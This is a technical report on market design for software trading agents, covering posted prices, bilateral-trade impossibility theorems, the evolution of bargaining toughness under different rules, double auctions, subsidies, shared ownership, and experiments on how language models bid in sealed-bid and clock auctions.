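In a related result from 2003, Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis found that bidders who simply dislike their rivals' profits bid above their own values in a second-price auction. Brandt, Sandholm and Shoham found in 2007 that such bidders' equilibrium bids do not depend on the number of bidders. Adding bidders to an auction therefore does not reduce spiteful bidding if the same few agents compete for survival across all auctions.

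Spiteful buyers pay more than truthful ones would, so spite too is the opposite of stubbornness. A developer who chooses between four models by running them against one another in second-price auctions and keeping the most profitable creates a population of four, in which selection pushes an agent with a value of 0.5 towards bidding 0.6. Measuring each model's profit against the same set of outside bids removes that incentive, because no model can then gain by making another pay more.

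## Posted prices in two-party trade

In a second-price auction, the highest rival bid sets the price, so an agent cannot change it with its own bid. When one buyer meets one seller, there are no rival bids, and the simplest alternative is for a third party to set the price before either side reports anything. Economists call this a *posted price*. For example, a marketplace might announce that a certain model of used bicycle sells for $50. Each agent then accepts or refuses, and the sale goes through if both accept.

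### What an agent can gain by refusing

The seller in the earlier bicycle example would accept $40, and the buyer would pay up to $60. At a posted price of $50, they each gain $10. If the seller's agent bargains as if it needed at least $55, it refuses, and both gain nothing. Refusing cannot bring a better offer, because no other price is available. Accepting too readily doesn't help either, since a seller whose true limit is $52 would lose $2 by selling at $50. The rule is therefore strategy-proof.

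With a posted price of $50, a buyer who sees that the seller's agent is stubborn can't respond by raising his offer, as he could in haggling. As long as the agent sometimes accepts, the buyer does best to accept if the bicycle is worth more than $50 to him and refuse if it is worth less, just as he would with a truthful seller.

Stubborn agents have less to gain from posted prices than from second-price auctions. An aggressive bidder in an auction can profit because rivals who expect to lose also lose nothing by bidding zero. At a posted price, a stubborn seller could profit only if a buyer accepted more often than he should, and the buyer would lose money on every extra purchase. Trade can still break down, because if one side always refuses, the other loses nothing by always refusing too. But nobody profits from the breakdown, and it ends as soon as agents on both sides start accepting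 again.

### Why strategy-proof trade comes down to posted prices

Hagerty and Rogerson (1987), in *Robust Trading Mechanisms*, showed that essentially no strategy-proof rule can adapt the price to the two parties. Their result assumes *budget balance*, meaning that the seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, and *voluntary participation*, meaning that neither side ends up worse off than if it had stayed out.

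For deterministic rules, the menus described earlier lead to a short proof. Under a strategy-proof rule, a trader's own report cannot affect the price at which she trades. The price the seller receives can therefore depend only on the buyer's report, and the price the buyer pays only on the seller's report. Budget balance makes these prices equal, so, as Dobzinski and Shaulker (2026) note in *Welfare Maximization in Bilateral Trade*, the price cannot depend on either report.

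An example shows why all pairs that trade must do so at one price. Suppose a seller with a limit of $40 trades with a buyer with a limit of $60, at $50, and a seller with a limit of $45 trades with a buyer with a limit of $70. A seller's price depends only on the buyer's report, so both sellers would face the same price with the $70 buyer. The $45 seller accepts that price, so the $40 seller would too. A buyer's price depends only on the seller's report, so the $70 buyer would pay the $40 seller $50, just as the $60 buyer does. The $45 seller must therefore also get $50 from the $70 buyer.

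The operator may also draw the price at random, provided the traders' reports do not affect the draw. Hagerty and Rogerson showed, under some technical conditions, that nothing else is possible. *Optimal robust bilateral trade* (Čopič and Ponsatí, 2016) proves this without those conditions and gives an example of a rule that looks like splitting the difference but amounts to a random posted price. Suppose values run from 0 to 100. The traders report their limits, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint with a probability equal to the gap in percentage points. If the seller's limit is 40 and the buyer's is 60, they trade at 50 with a probability of 20%, and the seller's expected gain is 2. If she claims a limit of 50, the price rises to 55, but the probability drops to 10%, and her expected gain falls to 1.5.

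A price drawn evenly from 0 to 100 would give both traders the same expected gains. It has a 20% chance of falling between 40 and 60, and its average within that range is 50. The rule removes the incentive to exaggerate by cancelling many sales that both sides wanted.

Designers have more freedom if they relax budget balance. *Robust Trading Mechanisms with Budget Surplus and Partial Trade* (Schwartz and Wen, 2018) describes a strategy-proof rule that yields more expected gains than any posted price, but the buyer sometimes pays more than the seller receives. For rules without randomness, *Multidimensional Bargaining and Posted Prices* (Hagen and Hernando-Veciana, 2021) extends the posted-price result to bargaining over quantities and prices of multiple goods, so offering several goods does not give designers the same freedom.

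Crawford also arrives at posted prices, but he starts from traders who think only a few steps ahead about each other. He finds that if the designer cannot observe how many steps ahead they think, only random posted prices keep truthful reporting optimal. The operator of a marketplace open to all kinds of software agents is in a similar position, since it may not know how they reason.

### Why some worthwhile trades must fail

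A posted price of $50 prevents a sale between a seller who will accept no less than $52 and a buyer who will pay up to $90. The VCG mechanism would let them trade. With one buyer and one seller, it charges the buyer the seller's reported minimum and pays the seller the buyer's reported maximum. The buyer would pay $52, the seller would receive $90, and a third party would have to cover the $38 difference.

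Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no voluntary rule can complete every worthwhile trade without outside money if the two values are independent and can fall anywhere in two overlapping ranges. This holds even if strategy-proofness is relaxed to *Bayesian incentive compatibility*, which requires only that telling the truth be best on average when the other side is also truthful. The result also covers free-form haggling, because for any equilibrium of any bargaining procedure there is a truthful rule with the same outcomes.

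In the case from the toughness model, where both values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, a rule that completes every worthwhile trade needs a subsidy. Under such a rule, trade happens whenever the buyer's value b exceeds the seller's value s, so a seller sells with probability 1 − s. She could pretend that her value was slightly higher, so the rule must leave her enough profit that she gains nothing by doing so. For each small step by which her value falls, her expected profit must rise by that step times 1 − s. Adding up these steps from s = 1, where she earns at least zero, gives a profit of at least (1 − s)²/2, which averages 1/6 over all sellers. By the same reasoning, buyers must also earn at least 1/6 on average. The two sides together must therefore earn at least 1/3, but the trades produce average gains of only 1/6, so the smallest subsidy that makes full efficiency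 possible is 1/6 on average.

Myerson and Satterthwaite show that, without a subsidy, the trades that take place must be worth at least 1/2 on average, whereas the average over all worthwhile trades is 1/3. The best rule completes a trade only if b exceeds s by at least 1/4. The double auction follows this rule in the equilibrium described earlier, as long as nobody is tough.

Trades at a posted price of 1/2 are also worth 1/2 on average, but the price selects them less well. It allows a sale between a seller at 0.49 and a buyer at 0.51, which is worth only 0.02, but prevents one between a seller at 0.52 and a buyer at 0.90.

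The impossibility depends on values being spread over overlapping ranges. In an example from the same paper, the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. The only worthwhile trade is between a seller at 1 and a buyer at 3, and a posted price of 2 always completes it. Myerson and Satterthwaite also assume that what a good is worth to someone does not depend on how much money they have. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, find that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible if people will pay more for the good as they get richer.

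### How evolving toughness changes the ranking

If nobody is tough, the double auction yields more than a posted price of 1/2, but it also rewards toughness, and the comparison should account for that. The calculations below are original to this report and apply the model of Heifetz and colleagues to posted prices.

Suppose first that the price stays at 1/2 whatever the traders do. A seller who is tough by ε accepts only if her value is below 1/2 − ε. A truthful buyer accepts with probability 1/2, and the seller's true profit on a sale is 1/2 − s. Her expected profit per meeting is

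½ ∫₀^(½−ε) (½ − s) ds = ¼(¼ − ε²)

which is highest at ε = 0. Toughness of 1/10 costs her 4% of her profit, so selection works against it only slowly, as it does against small misreports in an auction. If the buyer is tough too, he accepts less often. That reduces her profit by the same proportion at every ε, so zero is still her best choice.

Now suppose the platform adjusts the price to the values it observes. A seller who is tough by ε appears to have a value between ε and 1 + ε, and a buyer who is tough by τ appears to have a value between −τ and 1 − τ. The platform sets the price in the middle of the overlap, at (1 + ε − τ)/2, so each unit of toughness moves the price by half a unit in the tough trader's favour. If the seller is tough by 0.1 and the buyer is not tough, the price is 0.55. The seller then sells in 20% of meetings instead of 25%, but her average profit per sale rises from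 0.25 to 0.325, which raises her expected profit per meeting from 0.0625 to 0.0658.

The formula for the level at which toughness settles uses the probability of trade and the profits when nobody is tough. Here P = 1/4, U = V = 1/16 and G = 1/8, so

ε* = (1/4 − 3/16) / (1/4 + 3/8) = 1/10

and the same for the buyer. The double auction gave the same figure because the formula depends only on average profits per sale, and these are 1/4 for each side under both rules.

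When both sides are tough by 1/10, the price returns to 1/2 because their effects on it cancel out. But sellers with values between 0.4 and 0.5 and buyers with values between 0.5 and 0.6 now refuse that price. The share of meetings that end in a sale falls from 25% to 16%, and total gains fall from 0.125 to 0.096.

| Rule | Total gains if nobody is tough | Total gains after toughness evolves |
|---|---|---|
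| Every worthwhile trade completed | 1/6 = 0.167 | impossible without a subsidy |
| Double auction | 9/64 = 0.141 | 27/250 = 0.108 |
| Price fixed at 1/2 | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Price re-centred on observed values | 1/8 = 0.125 | 0.096 |

The double auction initially yields 12.5% more than the fixed price, but after toughness has evolved, the fixed price yields 16% more. A fixed price of p yields total gains of p(1 − p)/2, so any price between 0.32 and 0.68 does better than the double auction with tough traders.

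Heifetz and colleagues find instead that the double auction's trading rule gives traders the highest true gains of any truthful, voluntary and budget-balanced rule, even after toughness has evolved. But they assume that every rule re-scales to the values traders appear to have, which the re-centred price does and a fixed price does not. An operator who fixes the price loses some trades that a more responsive rule would have completed, but gives neither side a reason to become tough.

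### How much a fixed price can lose

A fixed price secures three quarters of the available gains when values are evenly spread. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, showed that a fixed price secures at least half of the gains if the median seller's cost is below the median buyer's value. When both values come from the same distribution, setting the price at the mean also secures at least half, according to Kang, Pernice and Vondrák (2021), in *Fixed-Price Approximations in Bilateral Trade*.

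For any share of the gains from trade, however small, there are distributions for which no fixed price secures it. *The Exact Welfare Guarantee of Fixed-Price Bilateral Trade* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the kind of market where this happens. The buyer's value is almost always ordinary but very occasionally enormous, and the seller's costs vary over the ordinary range. A price low enough for the ordinary buyer excludes sellers with higher costs, while one high enough to bring in every seller loses the ordinary buyer.

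Lin and colleagues calculate the exact share of the available gains that the best fixed price secures in the worst case. That price always secures at least 54% when the gains are as large as the item's average value to the seller, but the guarantee falls to 36% when they are a tenth of that value and to 26% when they are a hundredth. Fixed prices are therefore least reliable when the potential gains are small compared with the value of the goods.

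The same paper also shows that the best fixed price always achieves at least 73.8% of the highest possible *welfare*. This figure is more flattering because welfare includes what the item is worth to the seller if she keeps it. Suppose a house is worth $300,000 to its owner and $310,000 to a buyer. If they fail to trade, they still achieve about 97% of the possible welfare but none of the gains. Gains are therefore the better measure of what stubborn agents destroy. No strategy-proof, voluntary and budget-balanced rule can guarantee more than 73.8% of welfare, as one would expect from the posted-price theorem. The paper is a recent preprint, but its authors had a computer check the main proofs, and another group independently arrived at the same figure.

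Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) prove in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that a designer who settles for Bayesian incentive compatibility can always secure at least half of the available gains, and that no higher share can be guaranteed for every distribution of values. But the designer has to know how the values are distributed to find the best rule, and the theorem takes the traders' dispositions as given. When values are evenly spread, the best rule secures 84% of the gains before toughness evolves and 65% afterwards, while the fixed price secures 75% in both cases.

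Relaxing strategy-proofness for only one trader gains little in the worst case. In a rule by Dobzinski and Shaulker, truth-telling is dominant for the seller but only best on average for the buyer. The rule guarantees 74.6% of the maximum possible welfare, less than one percentage point more than a fixed price does.

### Prices that a platform learns

Choosing a good fixed price requires some knowledge of people's values, but it need not be detailed. Blumrosen and Dobzinski showed that a price equal to the median of the seller's distribution guarantees half of the possible welfare (recounted in Liu, Ren and Wang, 2023, *Improved Approximation Ratios of Fixed-Price Mechanisms in Bilateral Trades*). *Approximately Efficient Bilateral Trade with Samples* (Deng, Mao and colleagues, 2025) studies how to design trading rules from a sample of values. But if the sample comes from agents who will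 later trade at the resulting price, they have a reason to distort it.

A platform can run into this problem without asking traders for their values. Suppose it tries different prices and keeps the one that produces the most sales. At a price of p, a tough seller accepts with probability p − ε and a tough buyer with probability 1 − p − τ. The probability of a sale is the product of the two, which is largest at the re-centred price, p = (1 + ε − τ)/2. An operator who only wanted to maximise sales would therefore end up rewarding toughness.

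A returning buyer can gain by refusing a price below his value if refusing lowers the next price. Suppose the price is $50 today, and the platform will lower it to $30 tomorrow if he refuses but keep it at $50 if he accepts. If he values the item at $60 each day, accepting both times earns him $10 a day, while refusing today earns him nothing today and $30 tomorrow. Refusing is better for him if a dollar tomorrow is worth more than 50 cents to him today. The sequence of prices is therefore not strategy-proof, even though each day's price is strategy-proof on its own.

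*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies a seller who posts a price to the same buyer in every round and tries to learn what he would pay, while the buyer strategically refuses offers to bring the price down. The paper measures how much revenue the seller loses compared with facing a truthful buyer. The seller can make the average loss per round shrink towards zero if the buyer cares less about later rounds than earlier ones, but no pricing algorithm can do this if he cares about all rounds equally.

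Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014) and Drutsa (2017) found algorithms that lose much less to impatient buyers. After a refusal, these algorithms repeat the refused price for several rounds before lowering it, so a buyer who refuses a price it would be willing to pay has to wait for a lower one. This works less well against patient buyers, and a software agent that makes thousands of purchases a day has little reason to value a saving on the first purchase more than the same saving on the last.

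It is safer to set each agent's price using only other agents' behaviour. Even a price shared by many agents comes close to this. If a platform re-centres one price on the average behaviour of 100 sellers, a seller who raises her toughness by one unit moves the price by only 1/200 of a unit. In the evenly spread case, her best toughness against truthful buyers is about 0.001, compared with 0.11 when the price responds to her alone. All the sellers benefit from the small price rise, but only the tough one loses sales, so selection among them favours truthful agents.

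This protection weakens if one developer supplies the agents for all 100 sellers. The developer's choice of toughness then moves the price as much as a lone seller's would. If it trains its model to maximise its users' combined profits, it will again find a toughness of about 0.11 worthwhile.

### Prices that the seller sets

In real shops, the seller sets most posted prices and has no reason to set them at her reservation value. If both traders' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a seller with value s who posts a price p earns (p − s)(1 − p) on average, so her best price is (1 + s)/2. If the item is worth 0.4 to her, she asks 0.7. Such a price is itself a hard-line demand, and pricing this way prevents half of all worthwhile trades. Average total gains are 1/8, the same as with a price fixed at 1/2, but the seller gets twice as much as the buyer (1/12 against 1/24).

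Toughness beyond this gains the seller nothing, because she is already charging her best price and the buyer can only accept or refuse. The buyer can gain from toughness, because if the seller can see that he undervalues the item, she lowers her price to keep the sale. The toughness formula gives 0 for the seller and 1/5 for the buyer. His expected profit rises from 0.042 to 0.053, hers falls from 0.083 to 0.043, and total gains drop to 0.096.

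Tossing a coin to decide which side names the price makes the split fairer. Liu, Qin and colleagues cite a result by Fei that it also guarantees at least 1/3.15 (about 32%) of the available gains for any distributions. But the side that receives the offer still benefits from visible toughness. In the evenly spread case, the probability of trade and the profits are the same as with the re-centred price, so toughness again settles at 1/10 on both sides.

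A buyer gains from being tough only if the seller adapts her price to him. If a shop charges everyone the same, a single buyer's agent can do no better than accept any price below its principal's limit. If the shop tailors prices to individual agents, a reputation for refusing becomes valuable.

The payment protocols that companies published for AI agents in 2025 were mostly built around prices set by the seller. Under Coinbase's x402, a web server responds to an agent's request with a price, which the agent can accept or decline. In the Agentic Commerce Protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, the merchant's system sends the agent a basket with a total, and the agent has the same choice. Neither protocol originally had a step for counter-offers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the terms of a purchase and the user's authorisation for it, but does not prescribe how the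 price is set, so it can be used with fixed or negotiated prices. None of the three, as first published, required a merchant to quote every agent the same price. Whether a stubborn buyer's agent gains anything therefore depends more on the merchant's pricing policy than on the protocol.

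## Double auctions, subsidies and shared ownership

Whoever sets a posted price has to choose it in advance, often knowing little about what the item is worth to either side. In a market with many buyers and sellers, the operator can do better by basing the price on the offers of traders who don't end up trading.

### Dropping the last profitable pair

Suppose four buyers value an item at 10, 8, 6 and 3, and four sellers, each with one item, have minimum prices of 2, 4, 5 and 9. If the highest buyer is paired with the lowest seller, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on, the first three pairs would gain 8, 4 and 1, or 13 in total, while the fourth would lose by trading.

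A single price between 5 and 6 would let exactly those three pairs trade. But if the price is halfway between the third buyer's bid and the third seller's ask, that buyer and seller both have a reason to misreport, as in the two-party double auction.

*Trade reduction* solves this by using the third pair's reports to set the prices and leaving that pair out of the trade. The buyers at 10 and 8 pay 6 each, and the sellers at 2 and 4 receive 5 each. The two trades produce 12 of the 13 units of gain. The operator collects 12 from the buyers and pays the sellers 10, so it keeps 2 units of the gain.

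No trader can now gain by misreporting. The buyer at 8 pays 6 for any bid above 6. If he bids less, he misses a purchase that would have gained him 2. The buyer at 6 can trade only by outbidding the buyer at 8, and he would then pay 8. A seller with a limit of 4 who is tough by 1.50 asks for 5.50, so she falls to third place and loses a sale at 5. Truthful rivals have no reason to change their reports when they see that she is tough, just as in a second-price auction.

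*A dominant strategy double auction* (McAfee, 1992) describes a rule that keeps the last profitable pair when it can. It averages the reports from the best pair that should not trade, here 3 and 9. If all the profitable pairs can accept that average as a price, they all trade at it. In the example, the average is 6, the most the third buyer will pay, so all 13 units are preserved. If the fourth seller's limit were 11, the average would be 7, and the rule would use trade reduction instead.

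The pair that drops out is always the least valuable of the k profitable pairs, so the rule never loses more than 1/k of the available gains. However, Segal-Halevi, Hassidim and Aumann (2016), in *SBBA*, point out that this bound counts the operator's revenue as part of the gains, and that this revenue can be nearly all of them. Suppose nine buyers value an item at 100 and a tenth at 99, while nine sellers have a minimum price of 0 and a tenth has a minimum of 1. Nine pairs trade, the buyers pay 99 and the sellers receive 1. The trades are worth 900, of which the traders keep 18 and the operator takes 882.

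Segal-Halevi and colleagues propose a version with a single price and a lottery. In the four-pair example, the third buyer's bid sets the price at 6, and he drops out. The three cheapest sellers all want to sell at 6, but only two buyers remain, so the operator draws two of the sellers at random. If it picked the two cheapest instead, the seller with a limit of 5 would ask for less than 4 to be chosen and still receive 6.

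The VCG mechanism would let all three pairs trade, but it would charge each buyer 5 and pay each seller 6, so someone else would have to cover the difference.

| Rule | Pairs that trade | Total gains | Traders' share | Operator's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCG mechanism | 3 | 13 | 16 | −3 |
| Trade reduction | 2 | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| McAfee's rule | 3 | 13 | 13 | 0 |
| Single price with lottery | 2 | 10.67 on average | 10.67 on average | 0 |

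The lottery version wastes more of the gains from trade than trade reduction does here, because it sometimes leaves out a cheap seller, but the traders end up with slightly more. That could matter to an operator with competitors. Segal-Halevi and colleagues suggest that traders may move elsewhere if they notice the operator taking most of the gains.

With one buyer and one seller, the last profitable pair is the only one, so trade reduction allows no trade. Adding one more buyer can make a trade possible. Segal-Halevi and colleagues mention a mirror image of their rule in which the first buyer left out can set the price. Suppose a second buyer, who would pay $55, joins the bicycle seller with a limit of $40 and the buyer who would pay $60. The first buyer gets the bicycle for $55, all of which goes to the seller, and neither of them can change that price. If the second buyer would pay only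 $30, there is no sale. Hagerty and Rogerson's theorem does not rule out this rule, because it concerns markets with only two traders, where there is no third person whose report could set the price.

### Why misreporting fades in large markets

Most real exchanges set one price at which supply equals demand, rather than using trade reduction or a lottery. A trader whose offer falls at the margin can move that price. In a large market, though, any one trader is rarely at the margin, and even then the next offer is so close that they can't move the price far.

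The effect is easy to calculate for one version of the double auction, in which m buyers each want one item, m sellers each have one, and the operator chooses the highest price that clears the market. A seller who trades never sets that price, so she does best to ask for her true limit. A buyer sometimes does set it. Suppose he values the item at v and bids r. Bidding slightly more may win him an item he would otherwise have missed, which gains him v − r, but if he was already winning and his own bid was setting the price, he pays slightly more. When all values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, these effects balance at

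v − r = r/m, or r = mv/(m + 1).

A buyer who values the good at 0.6 understates that value by 0.3 when he faces a single seller, by 0.055 when there are ten traders on each side, and by 0.006 when there are a hundred.

*Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* (Rustichini, Satterthwaite and Williams, 1994) proves this pattern for double auctions in which each trader knows only their own value. In any equilibrium, traders misreport by at most a constant times 1/m, and the resulting inefficiency is at most a constant times 1/m². The inefficiency falls faster because smaller misreports block fewer trades, and those trades are worth less.

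Strategy-proof rules can do worse. An earlier version of *Convergence to Efficiency in a Simple Market with Incomplete Information* gives an inefficiency that shrinks only at a rate of 1/m for a rule with separate prices for buyers and sellers, and 1/√m for a fixed price. With a hundred traders on each side and evenly spread values, a price fixed at 1/2 loses about 5% of the available gains because the numbers of willing buyers and sellers seldom match. Trade reduction, which drops one buyer-seller pair, loses only about 0.06% of the gains, but the operator keeps about 3%.

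Rustichini and colleagues study how much traders misreport, but they don't model toughness or which dispositions spread. I expect the gain from toughness to fade for the same reason. Toughness helped in two-party bargaining because the other side gave way, but a buyer with a hundred sellers to choose from has little reason to bid more because one of them is stubborn. The stubborn seller still loses the sales that her toughness prevents.

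Azevedo and Budish (2019), in *Strategy-proofness in the Large*, turn this into a general standard for market rules. A mechanism is *strategy-proof in the large* if an agent that treats prices as beyond its control does best by reporting truthfully. A market with a single clearing price meets this standard. An auction in which winners pay their own bids fails it no matter how many bidders take part, because a bidder who knows roughly where the cutoff lies still saves money by bidding just above it.

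The standard is weaker than strategy-proofness in two ways. Truthful reporting need only be close to optimal, within any margin one chooses once the market is large enough. It also need only be so on average, given the probabilities of what others will report, rather than for every combination of reports. Azevedo and Budish explain that the standard is still stronger than requiring truth-telling to be nearly optimal in equilibrium, because it does not rely on one particular set of probabilities that everyone knows. That matters for a market open to software agents, whose developers may have very different ideas about how other agents will bid.

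Whether a market is large depends on the item. A seller with the only item of its kind has no competitors, even if there are a thousand buyers. Many of the contracts that companies now hand to negotiating agents involve one supplier and one customer with particular requirements, so market size gives these companies little protection.

### Paying traders to agree

Heifetz and colleagues examine three other ways of changing bargaining conditions in two-party trade. They start from the double auction in which toughness settles at 1/10 and total gains fall to 0.108 (27/250) out of a possible 0.167.

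One option is to pay traders for reaching a deal. Governments do something similar when they give tax credits for solar equipment, as do aid donors when they release money once a conflict is settled. Suppose an outside body pays each trader an amount α whenever a trade goes through. Without losing money, a seller who values the item at s can then accept as little as s − α, and a buyer who values it at b can pay up to b + α. This lengthens the range of values over which a deal is possible from 1 to 1 + 2α.

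If nobody were tough, the best subsidy would be 1/6 for each trader. Without subsidies, the double auction completes a trade only when b exceeds s by at least 1/4, which is a quarter of the length of the range. With the subsidies, the range grows to 4/3, so the required gap grows to 1/3. The two subsidies add up to 1/3, so they cover the gap exactly and every worthwhile trade goes through.

However, the subsidy also makes toughness more rewarding, because there is more to win from each deal. In the model, toughness always settles at a tenth of the length of the range. A subsidy of 1/6 each raises it from 0.1 to 0.133, and total gains net of the subsidy are 0.149. Completing every worthwhile trade requires a subsidy of 1/3 each. Toughness then rises to 1/6, which cancels half of the subsidy, so the traders bargain as they would with a subsidy of 1/6 and no toughness.

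Total gains, again after deducting the subsidy, are then 1/6, the most that trade can produce. The traders are tougher than before but 54% better off on average. A market operator who judged the scheme by how stubbornly agents bargained would wrongly conclude that it had failed.

The scheme is expensive, however. Half of all meetings end in a trade, so the subsidy costs an average of 1/3 per meeting, twice as much as it would without toughness. Heifetz and colleagues assume that the traders fund it through a fixed charge of 1/6 each before bargaining. A seller who values the item at close to 1 almost never sells, so once she knew her value she would rather stay out than pay. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem implies as much: the charge must be compulsory, or the money must come from elsewhere.

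### Blocking deals with small gains

An operator can also make toughness unprofitable by blocking the least valuable trades, which raises a trader's average profit per sale. Toughness is profitable only if that average is below 1/3.

Suppose the operator allows a trade only if the buyer's reported value exceeds the seller's by at least t. If values are evenly spread, the average completed trade is worth (1 + 2t)/3. At t = 1/4 this is 1/2, or 1/4 for each side, and toughness is profitable. At t = 1/2 it is 2/3, or 1/3 for each side, and toughness is no longer profitable. Heifetz and colleagues find that toughness then settles at zero.

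But only one meeting in eight now ends in a trade, and total gains are 1/12, or 0.083. That is 23% less than the traders earned with toughness under the looser rule. At an intermediate threshold of t = 0.4, toughness settles at about 0.045 and total gains are 0.095. Over this range, the rules that produce less toughness also produce less welfare. A price fixed at 1/2 also eliminates toughness without a subsidy, but its total gains are much higher, at 0.125.

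Heifetz and colleagues also judge rules by how much human traders feel they are gaining while they bargain. The stricter rule does better by this measure, with a gain of 0.083 compared with 0.072 under the looser rule. This is a weak reason to choose the stricter rule for software agents, because only the principal's true gain counts.

The strict rule would also be hard to enforce. A buyer and a seller who could gain 0.4 between them would both want to trade, and the operator would have to stop them. Heifetz and colleagues see a loose parallel in laws that impose a cooling-off period on some consumer contracts, because deals with small gains are the most likely to fall through when someone has time to reconsider.

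### Sharing ownership from the start

The third option works without a subsidy and without blocking any worthwhile trade. It changes who owns the asset before the bargaining begins.

Suppose two partners each own half of a business, and one will buy the other out. Each submits a sealed bid for the whole business. The higher bidder buys the other's half, paying half the average of the two bids. If each partner's value is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, in the equilibrium that Heifetz and colleagues study, both bid two thirds of their value plus 16.67. A partner who values the business at 90 bids 76.67, and one who values it at 30 bids 36.67. The average is 56.67, so the first partner pays 28.33 for the other half. The buyer gains 16.67 and the seller gains 13.33.

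Both partners have misreported their values. The one with the high value expects to buy, so she bids less than her value, and the one with the low value expects to sell, so he bids more than his. A partner who values the business at 50 is equally likely to buy or sell and bids exactly 50. But because both use the same formula, the partner who values the business more always bids higher and gets the business.

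A partner also no longer benefits from bargaining toughly. Suppose one partner is known to bargain as if the business were worth slightly more to her than it is. The other partner responds by bidding slightly more, which raises the price. The higher price helps her if she sells and hurts her equally if she buys. Before she knows her value, she is equally likely to do either, so on average she gains nothing from the other partner's response. In an ordinary sale, however, the seller always benefits from a higher price.

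Unequal shares bring part of this benefit. If the side that would otherwise have been the buyer starts with a share q of the asset, between 0 and 1/2, toughness on both sides settles at

3/10 + q/3 − √(9 + 80q)/15

when values run from 0 to 1. The table applies this formula and shows the resulting total gains.

| Buyer's initial share | Toughness on each side | Total gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary sale) | 0.100 | 0.108 |
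| 10% | 0.058 | 0.133 |
| 25% | 0.024 | 0.155 |
| 50% | 0 | 0.167 |

Even a small initial share helps, and equal shares achieve all the available gains. Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer's *Dissolving a Partnership Efficiently* had already shown in 1987 that partners can reach a fully efficient outcome without outside money if their shares are not too unequal. With two partners and evenly spread values, this is possible for any split up to about 79 to 21, though the simple average-of-bids auction is fully efficient only at equal shares. That paper took the partners' values as given, whereas Heifetz and colleagues show that partners with equal shares also have nothing to gain from a constant level of toughness.

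Dividing ownership suits cases where two parties acquire something together or where its legal ownership is unsettled. Heifetz and colleagues mention inventions that employees make with company resources. Under the "shop rights" doctrine in American law, the employee owns the invention and the employer may use it for free, so both start with a claim. Dividing ownership doesn't help someone who already owns a bicycle and wants to sell it, since she would first have to give half of it away.

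Equal sharing removes the gain from toughness even though it is not strategy-proof, so strategy-proofness is not necessary to remove that gain. Strategy-proofness does add a guarantee that holds however the others behave. The result for equal shares depends on both partners playing the same equilibrium, on values being evenly spread, and on toughness shifting an agent's valuation by the same amount whatever its principal's true value. An agent trained on many buyouts could learn to exaggerate more at some values than at others, which the model does not cover.

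## How language-model agents behave under strategy-proof rules

A strategy-proof rule makes truthful reporting an agent's best strategy, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent will report truthfully. The experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin showed that people often don't. If software agents make similar mistakes, a market can contain many misreports that earn nobody anything, and some of them will look just like stubbornness.

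### Why a rising price is easier than a sealed bid

An auctioneer can also run a second-price auction as an *ascending clock*. The price starts at zero and rises in small steps, and at each step every remaining bidder either stays or leaves for good. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. A bidder who stays until the price reaches her value gets the same result as if she had bid that value in a sealed auction.

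In 2017 Li proposed a stricter standard, which the clock auction meets and the sealed-bid auction does not. A rule is *obviously strategy-proof* if, at any point where a participant could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result she could get by staying truthful is at least as good as the best result she could get by departing. Ordinary strategy-proofness compares two reports against the same rival bids, so she has to go through the possible rival bids one by one, which Li's standard makes unnecessary.

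Suppose the item is worth 60 to a bidder and the clock price is 40. If she leaves, she gets nothing. If she stays and plans to leave at 60, at worst she gets nothing. Once the price reaches 60, she can't gain by staying because she would pay at least 60 for the item. With a sealed bid, the worst result of bidding 60 is also nothing, but the best result of bidding 50 is a gain of 60, if her rivals bid zero. To see that 50 is no better, she must notice that a bid of 60 would have won at the same price.

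A posted price also passes Li's test. If a seller's limit is $40 and the posted price is $50, refusing gets the seller nothing, and accepting can't leave the seller worse off than that.

### Sealed bids and clocks compared

Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, tested whether the clock helps language models as it helps people. Each auction had three bidders, with values drawn independently from $0 to $49. The clock did not reveal when rivals left, so it gave bidders no extra information about one another. The table shows the average difference between bid and true value.

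| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.50 | −$0.10 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.60 | −$1.20 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.30 | −$0.50 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.30 | −$0.30 |

All four models bid too low on average in the sealed format, and some bids missed the true value by $10 to $20. The clock format largely removed these large errors, even for agents that did not state the right rule. Claude's exit price missed its value by $0.27 on average when its written plan included staying in while the price was below value, and by $0.43 when it didn't.

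Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared five language models with human subjects in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*. They fitted a simple model of bidding to the average results of published human experiments, which rarely include individual bids, so the human figures are approximate. They report the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. In first-price auctions, the error was 24.8% for people and 27.6% for GPT-4o. In second-price auctions, it was 5.7% for people and 8.7% for GPT-4o. In a separate set of auctions, where one bidder's high value made high values for the others more likely, switching from sealed bids to an open clock reduced the human error from 9.3% to 3.5% and GPT-4o's from 10.7% to 0.8%.

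Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash also did worse in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. They did better in clock auctions than in sealed-bid ones where there were enough data to tell, but for each model one of the two clock formats produced only two usable bids. The strongest and weakest models did not follow this pattern. GPT-5-mini, the strongest, made almost no errors in sealed-bid auctions with private values. It produced no clock bids because it stated the best strategy outright and never completed the step-by-step procedure. Llama-3-8B, the weakest, did badly everywhere and worse in second-price auctions (55%) than in first-price ones (38%).

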